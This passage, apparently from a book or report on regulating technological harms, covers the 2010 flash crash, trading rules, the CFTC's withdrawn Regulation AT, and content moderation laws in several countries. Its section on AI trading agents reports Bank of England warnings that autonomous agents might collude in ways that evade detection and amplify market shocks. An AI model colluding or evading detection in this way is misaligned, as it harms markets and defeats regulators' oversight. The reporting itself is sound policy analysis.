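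Efforts to regulate license plate readers involved some of the same groups and laws as face recognition. The ACLU of Northern California and the EFF both worked on the issue in San Francisco, where the oversight chapter that contains the face recognition ban had covered plate readers from the start. That ordinance began as a response to a plate reader misreading Denise Green's license plate.

The new complaint, however, involves different victims and is about accurate records reaching the wrong people. The EFF accused San Francisco police of breaking California law by giving out-of-state and federal agencies access to the city's plate data, and said this was especially dangerous for immigrants and people seeking abortions. Zhou (2026) reports in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* that the department's own audit in May 2026 found 299 searches that the Northern California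 Regional Intelligence Center had run for federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year. The center had also run face searches for San Francisco's police when they couldn't run their own. The department cut off the center's access.

That complaint is harder to answer with a better product, because the cameras worked. It's close to what Hofer feared in 2019, and it now has identifiable groups of victims, which the general argument against monitoring lacked. Fresno's council still found a narrow way to answer it, because much of the campaign had been about Flock, and a city can drop one supplier and buy plate readers from another.

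## Technical framing: algorithmic trading after the 2010 flash crash

Campaigners for face recognition bans persuaded councils to see a software error as something police did to people. Financial regulators faced a much larger failure of automated systems on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in little over half an hour. They treated it as a weakness in how the market worked and wrote rules to make the market more robust. They didn't have to agree on who was to blame first, and people still disagree about what caused the collapse.

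In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the price, size and timing of orders with little or no human involvement. Large investors such as pension funds use execution algorithms, which break one big order into many small ones so that other traders don't notice it. High-frequency trading firms trade for their own profit, making huge numbers of small, very fast, fully automated trades, and typically try to end the day holding almost nothing. In *Material Signals*, MacKenzie (2018) put these firms' share of US stock trading at around half. One of his 194 interviewees told him in 2016 that an algorithm had to react to simple signals in less than a millionth of a second.

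### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Shares were already falling on the day of the crash because investors feared a Greek default. By 2 pm the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, was down 2.9 percent, according to the legal scholar Charles Korsmo. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

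Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, gave the official explanation in a joint report that autumn. High-frequency traders and other middlemen bought the first contracts and then tried to get rid of them, often by selling to one another, which raised trading volume. The fund's algorithm set its pace by volume, so it sped up and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

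By 2:45:28 there were buyers for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

Individual shares went on falling for several more minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level. The exchanges cancelled these 20,000 trades and let the rest stand, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back. By 3:08 pm, most prices had returned to normal and the market had regained most of the roughly $1 trillion in value it had lost.

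### What the high-frequency traders did

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the fund's orders were genuine hedging and made up only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day. Volume is a poor measure here because the same contract can change hands many times in a minute. The number of contracts the middlemen were prepared to hold matters more.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade between 3 and 6 May 2010. From more than 15,000 accounts, it identifies as middlemen those that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on the day of the crash or before it. The other middlemen, whom the paper calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. While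 prices were falling, investors selling for long-term reasons sold almost 34,000 more contracts than investors buying for long-term reasons bought, far more than the middlemen held at any point in the four days.

The researchers then tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently as prices fell. They compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, and found nearly the same relationship as on the previous three days, while the market makers' pattern changed. High-frequency traders in the E-mini thus seem neither to have panicked nor to have stepped in to stop the fall. Shortly before the five-second pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and prices dropped further. On ordinary days, too, they tended to buy the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price rose.

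People who blame high-frequency trading can use this evidence as easily as people who defend it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011 draft) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The abstract of the published version begins with the finding that the traders' behaviour didn't change. The data cover one futures market and leave out orders that never led to a trade. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the joint report relied partly on an early version of their analysis, so the paper and the report aren't independent.

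Other researchers explain the crash differently. One team argues that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Another found signs that better-informed traders were dominating the market hours before the crash.

### A focusing event without an agreed cause

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). It is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland argues that the event draws attention, and that what happens next depends on which groups are ready to use it.

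The flash crash fits the definition well. Two weeks later, senators heard evidence on its causes (Senate Banking Committee, 2010). The trade columnist Rob Daly recalls in *The Telltale Trade* that almost everyone blamed high-frequency traders at first. He thought the joint report meant that someone owed those traders an apology. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

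In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors had requested the arrest and accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they are filled to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced penalties of more than $38 million and his admission that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May 2010.

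City A.M.'s *Academic paper says “flash crash” trader Navinder Singh Sarao not the cause* reports that three American academics thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. He originally faced up to 380 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he got a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch other cheats. Stone thought blame was easiest to assign when a story had an intentional cause. Sarao gave this story one, but regulators had already written most of the rules by the time he became part of it.

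Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, asks why the event drew so much attention when its supposed impact is open to question. Writers sometimes use it to illustrate how high-frequency trading works, but more often as proof that trading algorithms are prone to run amok. He argues that the crash drew attention because it fit two old fears, of technology and of herds. An essay in Limn, a social-science magazine, notes that people had often justified automation by saying that cool machines would replace panicky human traders, and the crash seemed to show machines behaving the same way. Borch's account helps explain why a crash on one afternoon in one country came to represent the whole technology, and why the dispute over its cause hardly slowed regulators.

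### Rules that didn't need a culprit

On 20 May 2010, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, told Congress that the agency and the exchanges were already working on trading pauses for individual shares while they investigated the crash. Her testimony treats the pauses and the investigation as separate tasks. A pause gives buyers time to return whether the selling comes from hedging, cheating or a malfunction, so regulators could introduce it before deciding who was to blame.

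| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US single-share trading pauses | June 2010 | Exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. A system of price bands replaced this from 2013. |
| SEC market-access rule | July 2011 | Brokers check every order against credit and size limits before it reaches an exchange, including orders from clients who connect directly. |
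| Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act | May 2013 | High-frequency firms get a licence and label the orders their algorithms create. Exchanges charge for excessive numbers of orders. |
| MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets | January 2018 | Firms test their algorithms, tell regulators that they use them, keep records and can cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges can halt trading. |

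The SEC proposed the market-access rule in January 2010, four months before the crash. Focusing events often speed up a solution that somebody has already written. San Francisco's campaigners likewise attached their ban to a kind of surveillance law that several nearby cities had already passed.

The market-access rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, nearly collapsed. A technician installing new software in the summer of 2012 missed one of eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, that server began running old, unused code that sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought it. According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The agency fined Knight $12 million in 2013 in its first case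 under the rule.

Knight's collapse had an obvious culprit, a short causal chain and an exact time, but it never became a public cause. Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake. Some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones, but it would be hard to build a campaign on their behalf.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain such failures. Perrow studied cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. This happens because their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and one part's output feeds the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Min and Borch think automated markets are such systems, because competing algorithms react to the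 same data and to one another.

They still want trading firms to adopt the habits of very reliable organisations, such as reporting small errors early. But they warn that under some market conditions one firm's caution can make the whole market less stable. For example, a firm that switches off its algorithms when prices look strange protects itself, but if many firms do the same, buyers disappear.

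The trading pauses had a similar problem on 24 August 2015, when a steep fall at the opening triggered nearly 1,300 of them. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which traders struggled to price while the shares the funds held weren't trading. Flash events have also occurred in other markets, including US government bonds in October 2014.

### *Flash Boys*

For a few months in 2014, the public heard about high-frequency trading mainly as a story of cheating. Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* follows Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada who found that shares on his screen vanished when he tried to buy them. Shares trade on several exchanges at once, and when part of a large order reached the nearest one, fast firms detected it, got to the others first, and bought the shares there or raised their own selling prices. Lewis said on television that the market was "rigged".

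This moral frame had victims (ordinary savers), culprits (the fast firms and the exchanges that sold them speed) and a remedy, a trading venue called IEX. Katsuyama and his colleagues had set it up to blunt the advantage of speed by delaying every order by 350 millionths of a second. Within three months, the Justice Department confirmed an investigation, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing, and New York's attorney general sued Barclays for misleading clients about high-frequency traders on its private trading venue. In 2016, Barclays paid $70 million to settle and the SEC let IEX become a full exchange. Congress passed no legislation on the issue, and the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told a House committee that the markets were not rigged.

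The frame was factually weak because most small investors' orders never reached the exchanges Lewis described. Brokers sent them to wholesale firms that usually matched or slightly improved on the public price. The people who lost were mainly savers whose pension and mutual funds traded in bulk, and each of them lost very little, an amount that didn't appear on any statement. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later studied races between fast traders on the London Stock Exchange, using data that included failed attempts to trade. They estimated that such races cost investors around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, although the typical race was over a fraction of a penny per share.

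People inside the industry draw finer moral distinctions than Lewis did. MacKenzie describes elsewhere how they separate "making" algorithms, which post prices that others can accept, from "taking" algorithms, which quickly accept prices already posted. Makers present themselves as providing a service and may regard takers as parasites on it, although some firms do both. Spoofing, which Congress expressly banned in futures markets in 2010, ranks lower still. The stability frame largely leaves out these distinctions. Trading pauses stop makers and takers alike, and brokers' credit checks don't assess whether a strategy is fair.

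### The source-code fight

The SEC's market-access rule didn't cover futures, where the flash crash had started. The CFTC began work on its own rules in September 2013 with a public consultation. Its first full proposal, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), followed in December 2015. It would have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to check orders. Some firms that traded only with their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. They would also have had to keep copies of their source code and show them to the agency on request.

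The source-code requirement was the most disputed. A regulator reconstructing a crash can see what an algorithm did, but without the code it may not be able to tell what the algorithm was built to do. Trading firms' businesses depend on their code, and a copy in a government file would be another that someone could steal. The CFTC could already subpoena code, and firms wanted to keep the subpoena requirement. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo sided with them.

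The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) traces the proposal's history. The 2015 version drew 54 comment letters from exchanges, trade associations, public interest groups and others. After a public meeting in June 2016, the agency received 19 more, all expressing concern. In November 2016 it issued a softer version, which checked orders at two points instead of three and required the commissioners themselves to approve any demand for code. The 27 letters on that version included complaints that the rules were too detailed, duplicated existing checks and cost more than they were worth.

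Giancarlo became head of the agency in 2017, and the proposal stalled. On 25 June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw it. The majority went further than it needed to by also ruling out requirements for new classes of traders to register or to hand over source code without a subpoena, and it called the risk behind the proposal "perceived".

In December 2020 the CFTC adopted short principles in its place. These require exchanges to have rules that prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, to check all electronic orders before they trade, and to notify the agency promptly of significant disruptions. The exchanges write the detailed rules for trading firms.

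### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives the best general account of contests like this one in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. He argues that business usually gets its way on issues most voters ignore. Politicians gain little by learning the subject, so they defer to experts, most of whom work for the firms concerned. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have a reason to take it up, and expertise and private access matter less.

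MacKenzie found a similar pattern in the history of share trading. Traders and exchanges care constantly about how shares should trade, but politicians care only occasionally because they seldom gain anything from it.

Regulation AT fits Culpepper's account fairly well. The 2015 and 2016 proposals together drew only 100 comment letters, and the objections the CFTC recorded in its withdrawal were those a trading firm would make. But the final vote split along party lines, so the change of president in 2017 may explain the withdrawal as much as lobbying does. The firms' worry about stolen code was also reasonable, and a regulator might have given way to it without any pressure.

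Quiet politics did produce rules, as the table shows. Trading pauses and order checks protect trading firms from one another's mistakes at modest cost, and many firms could accept them. Registration and access to code would have made firms give up privacy, which mattered much more to them. That may explain why the first set of rules passed and the second didn't, although the SEC also had the advantage of acting soon after the crash.

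The case shows that governments can regulate a harm without moralising it. The technical approach had advantages over the face recognition bans. Regulators acted within weeks, didn't have to prove who was at fault, and could adjust the rules after seeing their effects. No rival group of victims emerged to demand a reversal, as relatives of murder victims could in New Orleans.

Because the problem was framed as technical, hardly anyone outside the industry had a stake in the rules. When the CFTC dropped Regulation AT, two commissioners dissented, but no crowd came to a public meeting to object. The technical framing also left out whether the race for speed is worth having. Economists have proposed replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that being a millionth of a second faster would no longer be profitable, but few voters have heard of the idea.

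### AI trading agents in 2026

The fund's algorithm in 2010 followed a fixed instruction, whereas an AI trading agent pursues a goal with little human direction and may learn a strategy that nobody wrote down. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has been warning about these agents for several years. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* describes a speech in which he said that "deep trading agents" might amplify shocks, or collude in ways that evade detection. Two learning systems could collude without communicating if each found by trial and error that undercutting the other cost it money later. Laws against price-fixing would be hard to apply because nobody would have intended the result. Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible, which identifies in advance who would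 be blamed.

Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets. The Bank's tone changed over the following year. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, urged central banks to adapt quickly. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human check on every action was unlikely to be realistic.

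In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering kill switches as one way to contain a failure. Min and Borch's warning applies here, since a switch that makes each firm safer could empty the market of traders if many firms used it at once.

*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee's assessment that month looked at what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that the committee was also concerned about payments and investment services. Experts can raise dangers like these before they have any victims, and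 central bankers have the standing to do so without a campaign behind them, but they have much less power to keep the subject in front of legislators.

The US CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026, with one session on how advanced AI may affect futures and similar markets and another on agents that trade on someone's behalf. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the agenda included no proposed rule or policy change. One of the forum's questions was whether existing CFTC rules apply to such agents. In 2020 the CFTC had turned down two of the tools that would have helped it find out what such agents do: registration of the firms that run them and access to their code without a subpoena.

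## Disputed framing: governments and content moderation

Trading rules drew little interest outside the industry, but almost everyone who follows politics has a view on what social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X should allow. Many people can also name someone a platform has hurt. Some blame the platform for leaving a post up, and others for taking one down.

Content moderation is how platforms decide which posts stay up, who sees them and which accounts to close. Platforms write rules on subjects such as hate speech, nudity and fraud, and find violations through user complaints and software. Some software compares each upload with a list of known files. Other software, called classifiers, learns from examples that people have labelled and estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. Human moderators, often employed by contractors, review some of the doubtful cases.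 The platform may then delete the post, attach a warning, show it to fewer people or suspend the account.

Other software ranks the posts that remain. It predicts which ones each user will watch, share or comment on, and puts those at the top of the feed. Amplification means showing a post to more people than would see it if the feed listed posts by time. Demotion means showing it to fewer, and the author often can't tell that it has happened.

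### Two opposite injuries

Moderation classifiers have the same trade-off as face recognition software. A lower threshold catches more threats but also removes more news footage of violence and more posts by victims quoting their abusers. Better software can reduce both kinds of error. But police and campaigners agreed that matching the wrong man's face was an error, whereas people disagree about whether a bitter joke about refugees is incitement or lawful opinion, and therefore about whether the software was right to remove it.

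Even good measurements don't settle whether content moderation is politically biased, because people can cite the findings that fit what they already believe. Mosleh, Rand and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users after the 2020 US election. Twitter suspended users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags about 4.4 times as often as those who had shared pro-Biden ones. The first group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions among Trump's supporters.

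People who complain that platforms leave up harmful posts and people who complain that platforms remove lawful ones want opposite laws. If a government fines platforms for leaving illegal posts up, they have a reason to delete lawful ones as a precaution, but if it forbids them to remove opinions, they have to leave abuse up. In content moderation, both groups make their claims from the start, whereas in New Orleans the interests of crime victims became a decisive argument only after the city had banned face recognition.

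### Political will and the power to intervene

Much the same platforms operate in most countries, but only some governments regulate how they moderate content. In *The Politics of Platform Regulation* (2024), the political scientist Robert Gorwa argues that the difference depends on governments' political will and their power to intervene. Political will is the demand for new rules that remains after companies, campaigners and foreign governments have tried to weaken it. It tends to rise after a shocking event, before an election, or when a determined politician adopts the issue. The power to intervene depends on having capable regulators and a market that companies don't want to leave, on how many institutions can block a law, and on how far people think the state should go in policing speech.

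Gorwa describes three strategies. Governments can contest the platforms' control by passing binding rules with penalties, collaborate with companies on voluntary commitments, or try to convince companies through takedown requests and private pressure, without changing any rules. Convincing takes the least effort and usually achieves the least. A government with strong political will but little power is likely to collaborate.

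New laws on content moderation are rarer than the news suggests. In *Robert Gorwa Tackles the Politics of Platform Regulation* (Hendrix, 2024), Gorwa said that Canada had debated several online-harms bills without bringing one into force. Britain published its first proposals in 2016 or soon after, and passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

A weakness of the model is that anyone who knows a law passed can look back and find enough will and power to explain it. Gorwa's evidence reduces this problem. He interviewed more than 75 people and obtained internal government documents, so he can often show what officials wanted, and what stood in their way, before the outcome was known.

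### Germany: a promise, then a law

Germany took in large numbers of Syrian refugees in 2015, and users complained that Facebook wasn't removing racist posts about them. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, formed a task force with Facebook, Google, Twitter and four German organisations working on racism, extremism and child protection. In December the companies agreed to check reported posts against German law, remove illegal ones within 24 hours and make reporting easier. The agreement carried no penalties, and the companies didn't sign it.

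The government had jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded child-protection body, test whether the companies were keeping their promise. Maas announced in 2016 that Twitter had deleted about 1 percent of the illegal posts users reported, YouTube 10 percent and Facebook 46 percent. Gorwa calls the test crude because the sample was small and the researchers lacked proper access to platform data. It was still politically useful because it let Maas accuse named companies of breaking a specific promise.

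Donald Trump's election in November 2016 and gains by the far-right Alternative for Germany made the governing parties worry about online manipulation before the 2017 German election. In March, Maas proposed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). It required the largest platforms to delete "manifestly illegal" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish reports on how they handled complaints. Repeated, systematic failures could bring a fine of up to €50 million. The law made platforms act on listed sections of the existing criminal code, such as the one on incitement, and created no new speech offences.

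Bitkom, an industry association, predicted that Germany's Network Enforcement Act would lead to a "deletion orgy". David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that the law rewarded fast deletion and had no real means of counting mistakes. In a survey of 500 German social media users in early 2018, 87 percent approved of the law at least somewhat.

The hardest obstacle was the European Union. Member states must send the European Commission any draft rules for online services and then wait three months for objections. A formal objection called a detailed opinion would have extended the wait past parliament's last sitting before the election and killed the bill. Andrus Ansip, the commissioner responsible for the digital market, wanted to send the German government a letter of complaint, but three senior colleagues declined to sign it with him. Officials told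 Gorwa they were reluctant to defeat Maas publicly in an election year, especially over hate speech in Germany.

The Commission bargained in private instead. Germany exempted messaging services and dropped plans to make platforms search for copies of deleted posts and store the deleted posts for prosecutors. The German parliament passed the law on 30 June 2017, its last sitting day before the election, after a 45-minute debate.

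Gorwa told Hendrix that almost every legal expert he consulted thought the NetzDG would have failed a challenge under EU rules, which let a company established in one member state serve the others. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against a similar Austrian law in 2023 on those grounds. So the NetzDG passed partly because officials who doubted its legality chose not to block it.

It is harder to say whether the law silenced lawful speech. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each received more than 200,000 complaints under the law. YouTube removed 27 percent of the reported posts and Twitter removed 11 percent, so the companies don't seem to have deleted everything that anyone reported. But they usually checked posts against their own rules first, and the figures don't measure how far they had tightened those rules to avoid fines.

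### France's failed copy

In May 2020, the French parliament passed a stricter law, proposed by the MP Laetitia Avia. It gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech, and one hour to remove terrorist material or child sexual abuse images when the police asked. Opposition senators sent the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, and in June the Council struck down its central provisions.

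The Council objected that the one-hour rule left the decision to officials and gave platforms no time to ask a judge. Under the 24-hour rule, platforms had to make difficult legal judgments quickly and risked punishment for each mistake, so they would delete lawful posts to be safe. Kaye had made the same objection to the German law, the NetzDG, but it was easier to defend because it allowed a week for less obvious cases and punished only systematic failure. The French government had enough political will, but in Gorwa's terms it lacked power, because sixty senators could take the law to an institution able to stop it within weeks.

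### After the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Only a few hundred people saw the original broadcast, but within hours users had uploaded hundreds of thousands of copies, some altered to evade detection. The attack was a focusing event for governments far beyond New Zealand.

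Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern at first sounded ready to pass a law, telling parliament that platforms were "the publisher, not just the postman". Her officials doubted that a small country could make one work. Paul Ash, who led the response, said later that New Zealand didn't have a "big stick". InternetNZ, a non-profit whose director knew Ardern from the Labour Party, also argued against rushing. New Zealand and France wrote the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to keep terrorist and violent extremist material off the internet. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and the largest platforms backed it in Paris that May.

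In Australia, ministers met the companies on 26 March, and several company representatives left believing that they would write a voluntary code together. But parliament was about to break up for an election, and within days the attorney general had a criminal bill ready. The Senate passed it on the night of 3 April, within minutes of its introduction, and the House of Representatives passed it the next day. Companies that failed to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly could face fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover, and their executives could go to prison. The opposition Labor Party criticised the bill but voted for it.

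Comparing Australia and New Zealand can't separate the effects of ideology and timing, because Australia had both a conservative government proud of its tough internet laws and an imminent election. Gorwa argues that political culture can't fully explain the difference, since Ardern's government itself proposed compulsory web filtering in 2020. He also suggests that New Zealand's voluntary approach may have changed the platforms more than Australia's law did. It turned the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a secretive industry body, into an organisation with its own staff and outside advisers.

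### Opposed laws in American states

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith decisions to remove it. Changing Section 230 takes agreement in Congress, where Republicans mostly want platforms to remove less and Democrats mostly want them to remove more. Both parties supported a narrow exception for sex trafficking, which became law in 2018.

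After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts. Republicans in states where they controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers wrote laws against what they called censorship. Florida's law prohibited platforms from banning political candidates. A Republican legislator worried that Nazis and child predators would register as candidates to protect their accounts, because registering required a two-page form. An amendment exempted companies that owned theme parks, including Disney and Comcast, both large employers in the state. Texas prohibited large platforms from removing posts for the viewpoints they expressed, and its legislators rejected exceptions for vaccine misinformation and antisemitism.

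Democratic states took the opposite approach. In 2022 California required platforms to publish their policies on hate speech, disinformation, harassment and extremism and to report how they enforced them. New York passed a law on hateful conduct after a gunman livestreamed a racist mass shooting in Buffalo.

By early 2023, legislators in more than two-thirds of the states had introduced bills on content moderation. Gorwa thinks many of them had little to lose, because they could take credit for a bill at once, while courts would take years to decide whether it was constitutional. Utah's Republican governor vetoed a bill like Florida's, partly because of the likely cost of defending it in court.

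Industry groups challenged the Florida and Texas laws, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Constitution protects a platform's choice of what to carry. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of opinions. That reasoning is a serious obstacle to Texas's approach and to any Democratic law that tells platforms which lawful opinions to remove. In 2025 California agreed not to enforce the part of its law that required platforms to report how they treated categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

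A related case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), concerned what Gorwa calls convincing. Officials in the Biden administration had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court rejected the lawsuit because the plaintiffs couldn't trace the removal of their posts to those officials, much like the job applicant who can't tell whether the employer or the software turned her down.

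Content moderation has most of the features of a politically legible harm, including identifiable victims, famous companies, specific events and organised groups that keep pressing the issue. It has still produced much less lasting American law than these features would suggest, because groups on each side can challenge the other side's laws in court or block them in Congress. Measuring the harm better wouldn't remove this obstacle, since the two sides disagree about which act is the harm.

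### What fitted existing law

The most durable rules deal with material that was already illegal or that hardly anyone defends. Platforms can also enforce them with fairly simple software. When someone identifies a child abuse image or a terrorist video, software turns the file into a short code called a hash, and other platforms can block uploads with matching hashes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a shared hash database. Nobody has to interpret the video again, although people dispute what belongs in the database, and heavily edited copies can escape detection.

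| Harm | Existing legal hook | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Possession is a crime in most countries. | Users keep posting new images, and private messages hide others. |
| Terrorist video | Many countries have laws against inciting or glorifying terrorism. | Journalists and researchers may have good reasons to show it. |
| Hate speech and threats | Germany and France already had criminal offences. | The meaning depends on context, so platforms may delete too much. |
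| Amplification | Recommending a lawful post usually breaks no law. | Every feed is different, and outsiders can't see what others saw. |
| Polarisation | None. | Researchers disagree about how much feeds contribute to it. |
| Moderators' working conditions | Employment and injury law. | Many moderators work for contractors abroad, under confidentiality agreements. |

The EU's rules show how much the legal basis for removing content matters. Since June 2022, the EU has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, the same deadline that the French Council had rejected. The EU's version lets platforms challenge an order in court and exempts material published for journalism, research, education or art.

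Amplification was also on the agenda in 2019. One of the four priorities that followed the Paris summit was to understand how algorithms lead people to more extreme material. Governments and companies agreed on a database and an emergency protocol for terrorist videos, but they agreed only to learn more about algorithms.

It is hard to establish how feed ranking affects people. In a study of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some people's ranked feeds with posts in time order for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation. Meta, which owns both platforms, had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual. Piccardi and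 colleagues (2025) had about 1,250 users of X install software that moved hostile partisan posts up or down their feeds. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a real effect but too small for anyone to sue over.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul argued that platforms had helped the group by recommending its videos. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the algorithms treated those videos like any others and the link to the attack was too remote.

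A claim that linked the harm more directly to a platform did better. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after imitating a choking "challenge" in a video that TikTok had recommended to her. In August 2024 a federal appeals court let her mother's lawsuit proceed. The court turned the platforms' free-speech victory in *Moody* into a new argument for the plaintiff, reasoning that if a feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect it, because that law covers what other people say.

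Moderators have suffered clear injuries but received much less political attention. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims from American moderators who developed post-traumatic stress and similar conditions after watching violent material. Former moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and its contractor there. During the German debate, lawmakers repeatedly asked Facebook how many German-speaking moderators it had. The NetzDG required platforms to offer moderators training and support, but politicians cared about the number of moderators mainly as a sign of how fast posts would be removed.

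### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, tries to regulate amplification without listing opinions to remove. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and then reduce the risks that arise from the design and use of their services (Rijo 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*).

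The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Companies must examine both their ranking systems and their moderation at least once a year, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, give researchers access to data, and let users appeal removals. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

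This changes what a regulator has to prove. Anderson's mother must connect a recommendation to a death, whereas the Commission can act against a platform that failed to consider or reduce a foreseeable risk. Brokers' duty to check orders before they reach an exchange is similar. The disadvantage is that the standard is vague. Companies write the first account of their own risks, and reasonable people may disagree about when a lawful feed endangers "civic discourse", another phrase in Article 34.

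In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including by selling blue "verified" badges to users whose identity X hadn't meaningfully checked. The investigation, which began in 2023, had also covered illegal content and disinformation, but the fine didn't. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports.

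That month the Commission imposed its largest DSA fine so far, €550 million, on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. The company had failed to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's preliminary findings a year earlier had used the duty to assess and reduce risks, but applied it to goods that were already illegal.

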